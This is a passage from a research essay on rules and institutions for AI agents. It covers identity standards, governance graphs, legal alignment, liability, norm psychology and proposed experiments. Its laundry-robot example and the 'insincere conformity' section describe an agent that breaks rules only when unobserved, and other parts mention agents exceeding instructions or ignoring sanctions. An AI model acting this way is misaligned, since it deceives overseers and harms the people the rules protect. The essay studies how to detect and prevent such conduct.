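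Payment companies and standards bodies are working on narrower solutions, including Visa, Mastercard, the card-standards body EMVCo and the FIDO Alliance, which sets login standards (McConvey, 2026, *Anthropic pushes Claude deeper into agentic commerce as identity standards evolve*). GLEIF, the foundation behind a worldwide system of company identifiers, has proposed a credential that would tie each agent to a verified organisation and show what the agent may do and for how long (McConvey, 2026, *Verifiable LEI model answers who sent an AI agent*). The organisation's identity would then outlast any one agent. FIDO also sees the EU's digital identity wallets as a possible foundation (McConvey, 2026, *EUDI Wallet provides baseline target for standards to enable agentic commerce*).

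These efforts had not solved the problem by September, when FIDO's head, Andrew Shikiar, wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that it was still unresolved who is really behind an agent's transaction and how anyone could confirm it. PYMNTS's *Why It’s Time to Know Your Agent* (2026) had made a similar complaint in June, using the example of a company whose agent compares suppliers and issues purchase orders.

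Another proposed institution is a shared reputation system. ERC-8004, a standard for the Ethereum blockchain, provides registries where agents can list themselves and receive feedback. The blockchain makes feedback hard to delete, but the feedback may still be false, because an agent's owner could have written it under other names.

### Three rival designs

Model Specification Institutions supply rules and leave much of the enforcement to trading partners. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, whose automated regulator reduced collusion in a simulated market, propose that the institution enforce the rules itself. A public *manifest* lists the rules. A program called the Oracle checks agents' logs and messages for violations, and another called the Controller imposes the penalties. A *governance graph* shows every status an agent can have and what changes that status.

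Each rule in the manifest has up to five main parts: who it covers, whether it requires, permits or forbids something, the action, the conditions, and the consequence of breaking it. A rule for the supplier example might read "purchasing agents / must not / accept money from a supplier / while choosing suppliers / or else they move from 'active' to 'fined'". Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues point out that instructions and training usually lack the "or else".

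The simplest graph has two states, active and suspended, so the institution must treat small and serious lapses alike. Adding a warning state lets it treat first offenders more gently, and a fourth state allows fines. Agents can return to active status by behaving well, so a single mistake need not exclude them permanently, as revoking a certificate might.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues set the penalty above the most an agent could gain by breaking the rule, which is enough to deter violations only if the Oracle catches every one. It might miss a bribe paid to a private wallet that doesn't appear in the logs.

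The proposed institutions rely only on formal penalties because AI agents may lack the moral commitments, emotions and concern for reputation that restrain people. They therefore don't need other agents to join a boycott. But a penalty works only if the agent cares about it, and the intimidating agent in the simulated town apparently did not.

*Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) starts from the sociologist Talcott Parsons, who argued that every lasting society must secure resources, pursue shared goals, hold its members together and preserve its values. Parsons divided each of these four tasks into four parts, which gives Ruan a list of 16 institutions for a society of agents.

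| Task | Institutions |
|---|---|
| Securing resources | Investment; production; entrepreneurship; economic commitments |
| Pursuing shared goals | Administration; executive; legislature and parties; authority and its legitimacy |
| Holding members together | Allocation of interests; citizenship and enforcement; courts and interpretation; shared norms |
| Preserving values | Education and culture; kinship and socialisation; moral community; ultimate values |

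Ruan broke these down into 64 functions and looked for public evidence of each around OpenClaw, the software that Rathbun ran on. At most 19% of the functions, or about 12, were present, and nothing coordinated the institutions. The institutions for shared goals and for preserving values were the weakest. Ruan found the same pattern in other tools for agents, including payment systems and ERC-8004, and concludes that markets build technical infrastructure and neglect institutions that carry values.

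The score depends on accepting Parsons's list, and Ruan gives a range of 17% to 30%. The list is useful for spotting gaps, such as a market with an excellent record of unpaid judgments but no court to issue them. It doesn't help the purchasing agent decide what to do about the official. Ruan also concedes that the list describes which institutions a society of agents needs but doesn't predict that agents will obey them.

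The third alternative is to build agents that follow existing law. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* that an agent could obey the rules that would apply to a human in its position, and interpret unclear rules using lawyers' methods. Developers could also borrow legal structures, such as an employee's duty in some situations to ask the employer for clarification. Courts and elected legislatures have already done much of the weighing of competing interests, and the agent's standards would change whenever the law did.

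Applied to the supplier example, the designs lead to different results.

| Design | Official's request | Unpaid judgment | Bribe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Specification Institution | The document or a jury decides which reasons are acceptable | The API confirms that the order is valid | An example or a ruling classifies the transfer |
| Governance graph | No effect unless the manifest covers political requests | A penalty until the retailer pays, if the manifest covers court orders | A fine or suspension if the transfer is in the logs |
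| Existing law | Often leaves the choice to the retailer | Requires payment | Treats it like a bribe to a human buyer |

Kolt and colleagues call legal compliance a lower bound because the law leaves so much open. An agent may also have to work out which country's law applies if the retailer, the supplier and the computer running the agent are in three different countries. Some laws are unjust, but agents that choose which laws to follow weaken the rule of law. Kolt and colleagues say an agent clearly should refuse to carry out laws that support genocide or slavery, but they find it harder to say what it should do about a tax law that harms a minority with little political power.

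The designs are compatible in principle. Law could set minimum requirements, a Model Specification Institution could cover what the law leaves out, and a governance graph could administer the penalties. Hadfield co-wrote both the Knight Institute essay and *Legal Alignment*, and the essay describes law-following AI as worth pursuing but insufficient.

The Singapore Consensus, which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, calls for research on IDs for agents, on markets suited to AI participants, and on reputation, mediation and contracts between agents. It also names Model Specification Institutions as a way to guide agents on acceptable behaviour, but it doesn't choose among the designs. It calls for common standards because these systems work only if most of the industry adopts them. It warns that some popular agents already ignore the files websites use to specify where automated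 visitors may go.

### Should AI agents punish people?

Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell think agents should help to enforce a community's rules, for example by refusing to trade with a company that flouts the law. They worry about what happens when agents replace human buyers who would have refused. Suppose a supplier can save $300 by ignoring a court order, and has ten customers whose future business is worth $40 each. If all ten would leave, the supplier would lose $400, so it obeys. If four of them hand their purchasing to agents that consider only price and quality, only the other six would leave. The supplier would then lose $240, so it ignores the order.

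One objection is that agents could punish too fast and too uniformly. In a human boycott, each buyer hears the news separately and decides whether to believe it. If thousands of agents consult the same API, a supplier could lose nearly all its customers within minutes over one mistaken ruling. Chan and colleagues propose *rollbacks*, which would cancel or reverse an agent's actions. A rollback could restore the orders, but perhaps too late to save the business. Requiring a human hearing before agents impose a large collective penalty would slow enforcement and protect suppliers from such mistakes, much as the Turkana expect people to consult others before beating a man.

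Agents might also enforce rules more completely than anyone intended. Kolt and colleagues note that lawmakers generally expect only partial enforcement. If a legislature sets a fine of $1,000 for late paperwork and expects officials to catch one case in ten, each violation costs $100 on average. Agents that reported every case would make the same law ten times as harsh. Communities could respond by lowering the penalties, but they would have to review many laws.

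Agents could instead pass evidence to people and let them decide on any punishment. That would keep responsibility with humans, and it makes sense for serious or disputed cases. But a retailer with thousands of suppliers could not practically have staff review every minor violation, and if staff ignored most reports, violators would have little to fear.

Enforcement could also be used to police opinions. In another scenario from the essay, a supplier's salesperson sends emails disparaging a racial group or a political party. Some communities would want agents to avoid the supplier in either case, some only in the racial case, and others in neither. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell don't want agents to pressure trading partners over party politics, and would leave other cases to each community.

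### Who controls the answers

Whoever runs an API that thousands of agents obey can influence a market without buying or selling anything. If the official in the example could choose the jury, she would no longer need to write to retailers. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell answer that democratic procedures should determine who selects the jury's members, as they do for judges and juries in court. Publishing standards and reasons would also make favouritism easier to notice.

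These safeguards leave out a check that worked in the boycott model, where buyers stopped supporting a guild that no longer served them. Agents built to follow an API automatically would keep enforcing its rulings however bad the rulings became, so their owners would have to provide the check by leaving. Owners can leave a trade association but not a compulsory state system, where elections and courts would have to protect them instead.

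AI systems could also end up setting their own standards. Kolt and colleagues warn of this risk when AI helps to write the laws that AI must follow. It could also arise in a Model Specification Institution if its predictions drifted from what people think, or if jurors began asking a chatbot how to vote. Regular cases before human juries would detect the drift in predictions but not the jurors' use of chatbots.

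If many groups set up institutions, agents may get conflicting answers. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell accept that a group needs a single classification, but point out that people already belong to many groups, and that wider institutions decide how far each group's rules extend. For example, a religious group in the United States may shun members who dress immodestly, but may not violate federal anti-discrimination law. *Beyond Named Mechanisms* (2026) similarly lists how an institution recognises, overrides or hands cases to other institutions as one of the basic features of any institution.

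Suppose the trade association forbids members to act on political requests, while a city requires them to drop any supplier that its labour office has sanctioned. If the association's document says that city law comes first, the agent should drop a sanctioned supplier. Retailers in different countries have no common authority to decide which rule comes first. For such cases, Kolt and colleagues suggest starting from the rules courts already use to decide which country's law governs a dispute.

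Retailers could also choose the most lenient institution. Chan and colleagues instead hope for a "race to the top" in which trading partners prefer agents with certificates for good conduct. That could happen if partners can tell strict certificates from lax ones and benefit from preferring the strict ones, which TRUSTe's customers apparently could not do.

### Would liability for operators be enough?

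A simpler solution would be to make the retailer pay for any harm its agent does. The retailer has money to lose, which gives it a reason to prevent harm, and it can choose, instruct and supervise the agent. Courts have already moved in this direction. Blycha and colleagues cite a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

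They also argue that a company can't excuse itself by saying that its agent was unpredictable. Published incidents have shown that agents exceed their instructions, so companies should foresee this kind of harm even if they can't foresee the details. On that view, Rathbun's operator could not escape responsibility by saying they had barely supervised it. The duties of developers are also before the courts. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging that it endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards.

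One open question is whether operators should face *strict liability*, meaning they would be liable even when they took reasonable care. Victims would not have to prove carelessness, but they would still have to show whose agent caused the harm. Blycha and colleagues think companies could not manage or insure the risk without infrastructure built for it. Liability would therefore depend on some of the same identity systems as the other proposals.

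The supplier example also includes harms that liability would not fix. If the retailer drops a supplier to please the official, the supplier may have no legal claim, because businesses are usually free to choose whom they buy from. In the second problem, a court has already found the retailer liable, but the supplier still has not been paid. The supplier could go back to court to enforce the judgment, at further expense. The retailer might pay sooner if other suppliers' agents refused to deliver until it did.

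## What research on the underlying cognition would have to study

The proposed institutions can only help an agent that recognises when a question arises about what is acceptable, finds out who can answer it, and acts on the answer even when nobody is checking. People do this every day, but psychologists disagree about how. Their accounts suggest different ways to build an AI agent that can do the same.

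### An inborn psychology of norms

In *A Framework for the Psychology of Norms*, Sripada and Stich (2012) propose that people are born with two linked mechanisms. The first detects signs that the local group has a norm and infers what it requires. The second stores the norm, detects violations, and motivates the person to follow the norm and punish violations. At the care home described earlier, the new employee would pick up the rule for the snack queue without trying when she saw a colleague correct someone. Later she would feel annoyed when a visitor stood in the wrong place.

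On this account, people follow norms partly for the norms' own sake, which psychologists call *intrinsic motivation*. For example, people tip in restaurants they will never visit again. Children who learn that hitting babies is wrong also get angry at people who do it, although adults seldom teach them to get angry.

Sripada and Stich find the best evidence in economic experiments, such as one that Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter published in 2002. They put 240 people into groups of four and gave each person 20 units to keep or invest. Each unit invested paid 0.4 units to every member. If all four invested everything, each ended with 32 units, but someone who kept everything while the other three invested ended with 44. Players could then spend 1 unit to take 3 from another member. Players were anonymous and changed groups after each of the six rounds, so punishers could not benefit from any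 improvement they caused. Even so, 84.3% of players punished at least once, and 34.3% did so five times or more.

Sripada and Stich leave open two questions that a designer of AI agents also faces. The first is which cues children use to recognize that a norm exists. Punishment can't be the only one, because children learn some rules before they have seen anybody break them. Explicit instruction seems to help, and researchers recorded a lot of it in a Luo-speaking community in Kenya and in a toddler classroom in New York State. The second question is how people store norms. They might store general rules, or remember clear examples, such as stealing from a church collection plate, and judge a new act by its similarity to those. If they use examples, their judgement of the same act could change depending on which examples came to mind.

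### Learning to think about norms

In *Rethinking Norm Psychology* (2023), the psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues that this evidence doesn't show that the mechanisms are inborn. Reading is important in many societies, yet nobody is born with a mechanism for it. All societies may have norms because they face similar problems and tackle them with the same general abilities. Children can also learn a lot that adults don't mean to teach, for example from casual remarks about what other people do.

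Heyes also notes that people confuse what is common with what is right. When researchers told children aged 4 to 13 that members of a group usually listened to one kind of music, the children disapproved of a member who listened to another kind, and said things like "that's not allowed". A mechanism that dealt only with norms should not respond so readily to how common a behavior is. Field experiments suggest that people rarely sacrifice something to punish someone on a stranger's behalf when nobody is watching. Players in laboratory experiments may punish more because they want to impress the experimenter.

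Heyes's own account has two layers. The first is a set of general abilities that people share with many animals. A child repeats whatever has earned smiles. She also finds familiar behaviour pleasant and unfamiliar behaviour unsettling, so she is friendlier to people who do the usual thing. In this way she rewards compliance without having any idea of a rule. With enough repetition, an act can become enjoyable in itself, as standing up when an adult entered the room may have been for a Victorian child.

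The second layer is explicit thought about what is allowed or required. Children develop it from what other people say about behaviour. Heyes calls it a *cognitive gadget*, a specialised way of thinking that people learn from one another.

To test the two theories, Heyes proposes asking whether a child's surroundings contain enough information for the child to learn an ability. The ability is probably inborn if the child has it before having had a chance to learn it, and probably cultural if it varies with how much the people around the child discuss rules. Researchers could run a version of this test on language models that they could never run on children. They could take two copies of the same text, remove every passage in which people comment on one another's conduct from one copy, train a small model on each, and see which abilities only the model trained on the full text has.

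Other researchers question Heyes's account of both layers. The philosopher Jonathan Birch, in *Affect Is at the Heart of Norm Psychology* (2023), finds her account of the first layer too minimal and gives emotion a central place. Kim Sterelny suspects that the second layer is ordinary thinking about a special subject, and Heyes concedes in *Rethinking Norm Psychology in Good Company* (2023) that he may be right.

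In *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms*, Westra and Andrews think there is probably no single system behind norm-following, and that the mechanisms vary between norms and between people. One employee might keep to the snack queue out of habit and another because she fears being told off. If AI agents are similarly mixed, a good score on one kind of rule would be little help in predicting the score on another, and uneven results like those in the café test would be expected.

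### Doing what someone like me would do

*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) explains norm-following without appealing to rewards or preferences. It models a person as something like a language model that has absorbed a culture. The person acts by completing a pattern, in effect working out what someone like them would do in the circumstances.

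In their example, a woman called Alice sees an apple and a banana on a table. She remembers that she is hungry and likes apples, so the likely completion is that she eats the apple. If she also remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save it for him, she probably eats the banana. A memory that eating apples is forbidden would have a stronger effect and would come to mind in many more situations. She doesn't need to remember not to eat the plate, because that knowledge is built into the network that completes the pattern.

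In this theory, a sanction conveys information. Suppose somebody tells a friend that the prime minister behaved disgracefully. The prime minister doesn't hear it and loses nothing, but the friend learns what people expect of prime ministers and may judge the next one accordingly. In Hadfield and Weingast's market, by contrast, a boycott deters the seller because it takes away sales.

Leibo and colleagues also distinguish *explicit norms*, which people can state and have to recall, from *implicit norms*, which repetition has built into the network. A new employee who has just read that visitors must sign in may forget the rule when she is busy, but she will still lower her voice near a sleeping resident. When the two kinds conflict, people tend to follow the implicit norm, and argument hardly changes it. On this view, even weighing options by their consequences is a norm that some communities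 teach. Hadza bow makers in Tanzania make very effective bows without understanding some of the design trade-offs, and mostly explain their choices by saying that this is the Hadza way.

Leibo and colleagues argue that their theory is simpler than theories of rational choice because it uses only one mechanism. But that mechanism is a network containing most of a culture's knowledge, including how people respond to gains and losses. They say the network can reproduce any effect of incentives, which makes the theory hard to refute unless researchers specify the network's contents in advance. The theory also starts with adults who already have a culture, so it explains little about how a group without norms would get its first ones.

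### Smith's impartial spectator

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell take their model of a trustworthy agent from Adam Smith. Smith thought that each of us carries an imaginary observer, fair-minded and well informed, who judges our conduct by the community's standards. A moral person wants to avoid deserving blame, even when nobody would find out, because an undiscovered act can still be "the natural and proper object of blame".

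Suppose a carer on the night shift skips a check on a resident who turns out to be fine. A forecast of her colleagues' reactions would predict no consequences, because nobody will know, but Smith's imagined spectator knows and disapproves. The essay proposes giving AI agents a digital equivalent of this spectator, which would have to keep learning from other people's judgements because the standards change. Smith was arguing against philosophers who thought people could reason their way to moral truths as they do in mathematics, and the essay similarly objects to giving an AI system a list of principles.

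### Where the predictions differ

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) compares accounts by whether they hold that normative thinking is automatic, that the mind stores norms in a special form, that the mechanisms are inborn, and that people follow norms as ends in themselves. The last difference matters most for an AI agent that will often work unobserved. The table compares three of the accounts above with Hadfield and Weingast's buyers, who plan ahead and respond to expected losses. Some entries are inferences, because the researchers did not all discuss the same cases.

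| Situation | Inborn norm psychology | Heyes's two layers | Pattern completion | Planning around losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody could discover a violation | People often comply anyway | They comply where habit or past approval has made it rewarding | They comply if that is what someone like them does | They break the rule if it pays |
| A behaviour is common, but nobody has said it is required | Little effect on what people think is required | They tend to think it is required | They tend to copy it | No effect unless they expect sanctions |
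| People express disapproval, but the offender loses nothing | Observers may infer a norm | They respond if disapproval already feels bad | It changes behaviour like any other sanction | It matters only as a warning of later losses |

The evidence on confusing the common with the right favours Heyes in the second row. The first row is less clear, because Heyes's field evidence is about how seldom people punish, and they might still obey rules in private. Researchers could test the third row on language models by changing the café test so that some newcomers see a red cross after a violation but lose no points, while others lose points but see no cross. If pattern completion explains their behaviour, the cross alone should work nearly as well as both together.

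Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, warn against assuming that AI agents follow norms by any of these human routes. They would first establish whether a group of agents has a norm at all, using three tests:

1. Does behaviour in the group become more uniform?
2. Does the uniformity disappear when agents can no longer reward or punish one another? If the agents have never kept it up by such means, something else explains it, just as animals in a dry landscape all drink at the only water source.
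3. Do similar groups settle on different behaviour? If they all end up in the same place, the structure of the situation probably forces them there.

High-speed trading fails the third test because every such market moves towards the fastest possible speed. Competing firms cut a signal's round-trip time between Chicago and New York from 16 milliseconds to 13 with a new cable, then to 8.5 with microwaves. By contrast, pricing algorithms in a simulated market learned to keep prices high and punish undercutting with price wars, but settled on different prices in different runs, even though all 1,000 runs had the same settings.

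Anagnou and Salge would first find a norm, then ask what maintains it, and in particular what each agent has at stake. Researchers usually supply the stake by telling an agent to maximise points. A language model may also have picked up something like a concern for approval from its training. An experimenter could test for this by giving agents no goal and seeing whether criticism from others changes their behaviour. Such a test might have predicted that sanctions would not work on Anchor, the agent in the simulated town that kept offending after it was punished.

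### Competence and compliance in mathematical form

Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell define both qualities for any agent, whatever its psychology. Their description of a community has three parts:

- The classification, C, labels every action in every situation as permissible or impermissible.
- The sanctioning scheme, σ, gives the probability of each response that each member might make to a violation.
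- The joint policy, π*, describes how everyone behaves, including when they punish. It is an equilibrium if no member could do better by changing only their own behaviour.

A newcomer doesn't know which combination of C, σ and π* it has entered. It starts with a probability for each possibility and updates these as it watches, asks and makes mistakes. Its reward is what it gains from its work minus the sanctions it expects. A good plan also accounts for what the newcomer would learn from each action, so asking a question can be worth the time. This kind of problem is called a *Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process*.

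An agent is *ε-competent* if, across the communities it might enter, it earns within ε of what it would have earned had it known the rules from the start. In some communities, a small ε is impossible. For example, if agents can discover a rule only by breaking it, even a perfect learner will sometimes be punished. Human communities are probably easier than that, because they have many rules to learn from and institutions that can explain them.

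Compliance depends on *sanction regret*, the number of punishable acts an agent commits beyond those in π*, with later acts counting for less. The count includes acts that nobody noticed.

A penalty that deters a human carer may not deter a robot that is harder to detect. Suppose a robot carries laundry through a care home once by day and once at night. Cutting through the residents' lounge saves it 2 points. Half of all homes forbid this, and the robot can find out whether its home does by asking a nurse, which takes time worth 1 point. In homes that forbid it, a robot or carer caught in the lounge loses 10 points. Staff catch everyone by day. At night they hear a human carer half the time, so a carer who cut through would lose 3 points on average (2 − 5). They hear the quiet robot only one time in 20, so it would gain 1.5 points on average (2 − 0.5).

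Over 100 days, a robot that knew the rules from the start could earn 150 points in a home that forbids the shortcut and 400 in one that allows it. The table leaves out discounting.

| Robot | Points where forbidden | Points where allowed | Average shortfall (ε) | Violations where forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks, then cuts through at night even where forbidden | 149 | 399 | 1 | 100 |
| Asks, then obeys | −1 | 399 | 76 | 0 |
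| Never asks and never cuts through | 0 | 0 | 275 | 0 |

The first robot is almost perfectly competent but breaks the rule every night. The second is trustworthy but scores worse on competence, so a developer who trained only for competence would get the first. The third resembles the programs that avoided penalties in the café by standing still. A manager who counted sanctions would also badly misjudge the first robot, because staff would catch about five of its 100 violations, so measuring compliance requires someone who can see the violations that the community misses.

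The example also shows a problem with the definitions. Going round the lounge is an equilibrium among human carers because none of them would gain by cutting through. The robot can gain, so its arrival ends the equilibrium, and the home would have to catch it on more than one night in five to restore the equilibrium. The essay recognises that AI systems may find ways around existing enforcement, but its definition of competence measures an agent against an equilibrium that the agent's arrival may have upset.

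### Working out what the rule is

When a group goes quiet after a newcomer speaks, the newcomer has to work out what it did wrong. An experimenter could tell the newcomer that one of eight features of a message is compulsory and let it choose which messages to try. Leaving out one feature at a time might take seven messages, while leaving out half of the remaining candidates each time takes three. The experimenter would count how many messages beyond three the newcomer needs.

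Later versions could include punishers who miss violations or act on a grudge. They could also vary the cues, so that some newcomers see sanctions, others get instructions, and others see only which behavior is common. Researchers should separately score how well agents learn from other agents' violations, because Li and colleagues found that current models learn mostly from their own.

A newcomer must also judge acts that nobody in the group has tried. Suppose staff stop people from carrying hot tea or hot soup through the lounge but ignore cold water. Researchers could ask an agent whether the staff would object to a hot iron or a kitchen knife. An agent that had inferred a rule against hot liquids would predict no objection to either. One that judged by similarity might predict an objection to the iron, and one that had inferred that the staff fear injuries would predict objections to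 both. The agent would give a probability for each act before the researchers asked the staff. Its forecasts are well calibrated if the staff object to about 70% of the acts to which it gives a 70% chance of objection. The pattern of its mistakes would suggest whether it stores rules, examples or purposes.

### Finding out whom to rely on

A harder version of the Skymeadow test would give the village different authorities for different subjects and include someone with a grand title whom everyone ignores. Each consultation would take some of the newcomer's time. Researchers could record how often the newcomer took its questions to the right authority and how much time it spent consulting the wrong ones.

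Half of the situations should need no ruling at all, so that the researchers can count needless questions as well as missed ones.

Predicting who will comply is a different task from predicting who will enforce, since some people follow the rules but never object when others break them. An experimenter could give simulated residents separate tendencies to comply and to enforce, let the agent watch them, and then ask it to forecast what each will do. Its forecasts should be more accurate than those of a program that predicts the group's average for everyone.

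The agent also has to predict how people will act together, because it could predict each person correctly and still be wrong about the group. If ten bystanders each have an independent 30% chance of objecting to a violation, the chance that at least one will object is 97%. If they all wait to see what the senior nurse does and then copy her, and she objects 30% of the time, the chance is only 30%.

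To use reputations well, an agent has to decide how much weight to give each report now. If owners have about a 10% chance of replacing an agent's underlying model each month, a report from a year ago has only a 28% chance of describing the current software. Several reports may also repeat one original complaint. Researchers could generate reports with known ages, sources and error rates, and compare the agent's trust in each partner with the trust that Bayes' rule would justify. They could then replace a partner's model and see whether the agent stops relying on the old reports.

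### Deciding when to punish and noticing change

*An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2024) describes a model of norm enforcement with five capabilities. A detector spots conduct that a norm covers, an evaluator decides whether it was a violation and what sanction fits, and an executor applies the sanction. A controller then checks whether the sanction worked, and a legislator revises the norms if necessary. In one of the paper's examples, an agent that misses a deadline is not fined if it was dealing with an emergency.

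Researchers could test the evaluator with the stories that Mathew told the Turkana. An AI agent would read about a coward who is clearly guilty, one who may have been ill, and one whom another group is responsible for punishing. The researchers would ask what sanction, if any, it would impose, and compare its answers with the Turkana's.

The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If punishing an innocent person does three times as much harm as letting a guilty one go, the agent should punish only when it is more than 75% sure of guilt. A second measure, which matches the controller's job, is whether the same person offends again after the agent sanctions them.

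Finally, groups don't always announce when they change a rule. Suppose staff used to correct 80% of the people who broke a rule, and the agent thinks there is a 1% chance that they have dropped it. After five consecutive uncorrected violations, the agent should be more than 95% sure that they have. If staff had corrected only 20% of violations, it would need 34 uncorrected violations to be that sure. Researchers could change a rule halfway through a test and compare the number of violations the agent needs with these figures. They should also leave the rule unchanged in some runs, to count how often the agent wrongly concludes that it has changed. If nobody broke the rule, the agent would learn nothing by waiting and would have to ask.

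Leibo and colleagues cite an experiment in which a whole group adopted a new convention once about 25% of its members consistently followed it. A test could have 20% of a group switch conventions in some runs and 30% in others, and ask the agent to predict which convention the group will adopt. Their theory also implies that an agent should be slower to drop a rule it learned in training than one it only read in its instructions. Researchers could test this by teaching the same rule both ways and then reversing it.

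### A separate module or a general learner

Wynn and colleagues favour a separate normative module with built-in assumptions about what a norm looks like and how to apply it. The module can run on a stronger model than the rest of the agent, and developers could inspect or replace it without retraining everything else. The idea is older than language models. Yan and colleagues review an architecture called BOID, in which an agent has obligations alongside its beliefs, desires and intentions. A fixed order of priority settles conflicts between them. Programmers make the agent selfish by ranking desires above obligations, and socially responsible by doing the reverse.

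These older designs mostly needed a programmer to decide how to write a norm down. A module built on a language model doesn't, but the modules in Wynn and colleagues' study edit a finished message. That may be enough for a rule about writing style, but if a purchasing agent chooses a supplier because of a bribe, rewording the order afterwards would not help. If Westra and Andrews are right about people, a single module might also work for some kinds of norm and fail on others.

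The alternative is to train the whole agent in many different communities until it learns what they have in common, such as that people tend to look at whoever has just broken a rule. The essay calls this *normative meta-learning*. Heyes's first layer suggests that general learning can achieve a lot, but also that it leads people to treat common behaviour as compulsory. The newcomers made a similar mistake when they copied their neighbours' stars. A general learner is also harder to correct, because nobody can locate where it stores a rule.

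The psychologists' dispute doesn't settle the engineering question, because software may not need a specialised mechanism even if people evolved one, and may need one even if people didn't. A fair comparison would give both designs the same base model, information and amount of computation, tell both that the group has an unstated rule, and then test them on kinds of rule that neither had seen in training.

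The two approaches can also be combined. Leibo and colleagues point out that changing a model's weights produces more reliable behaviour than giving it instructions. Developers could therefore train in the few limits that should hold everywhere and keep local rules, such as a care home's queueing rules, in a memory that the agent can update on the day they change.

### Can an agent learn the rules without learning to cheat?

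The laundry robot cheats using the skills this research would study. It identifies the rule, predicts who would enforce it, and notices that nobody would hear the robot at night. An agent that conforms only when it might get caught shows *insincere conformity*.

Developers can't simply withhold the knowledge that makes this possible. An agent needs to know how reliably people enforce a rule to tell whether the rule is still in force, or whether others will join a boycott. But the risk of punishment depends on both the chance that the community would condemn an act and the chance that somebody finds out. A developer could train the agent to estimate both but use only the first when choosing its own conduct. This is roughly what Smith's spectator does. A robot that treated every violation as if staff had seen it would expect to lose 8 points by cutting through at night (2 − 10), so it would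 go round.

Training has to penalise violations whether or not the community catches them. If developers penalise only those that are caught, they teach the agent to avoid being caught. In a simulated group, the researchers wrote the rule and can penalise every violation, including those that no simulated neighbour noticed. It therefore looks possible in simulations to train an agent to be competent without making it insincere. In real communities nobody has a complete list of violations, so it is unclear whether the agent would still follow the rules there when unobserved.

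Researchers could compare how often an agent breaks a rule when it believes others can see it with how often it does so when it believes they can't, while secretly recording both. If the agent breaks the rule 2% of the time in view and 30% in private, the gap is 28 percentage points. A small gap is less reassuring if the agent suspected a test, since it would have behaved as though someone were watching.

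People would not score zero either. But research reviewed in the Stanford Encyclopedia entry suggests that people who have internalised the norm against breaking promises may need self-control to break one. The laundry robot has no such resistance to overcome. Heyes's account suggests that an agent might acquire this resistance if others approved of its compliance so consistently that complying became rewarding in itself, but nobody has shown that this works for a language model.

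If Leibo and colleagues' theory applies to language models, insincerity may depend more on the role the model is playing than on a hidden goal. The same model might go round the lounge when its instructions describe a conscientious carer, and cut through it when they describe a clever employee who gets things done. An experimenter could change only that description and measure whether private violations increase. If they did, an agent that passed a test in one role might fail it in another.

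Sanction regret also doesn't distinguish between secret cheating and open disagreement. A carer who thinks it cruel to keep a resident waiting in the snack queue might serve him first and tell the manager why. According to the essay, a competent agent should be able to distinguish a deliberate challenge to a norm from a mistake, and to warn the people it works for about the consequences they may face from the challenge. A measure of compliance should therefore record whether the agent told anyone what it had done.
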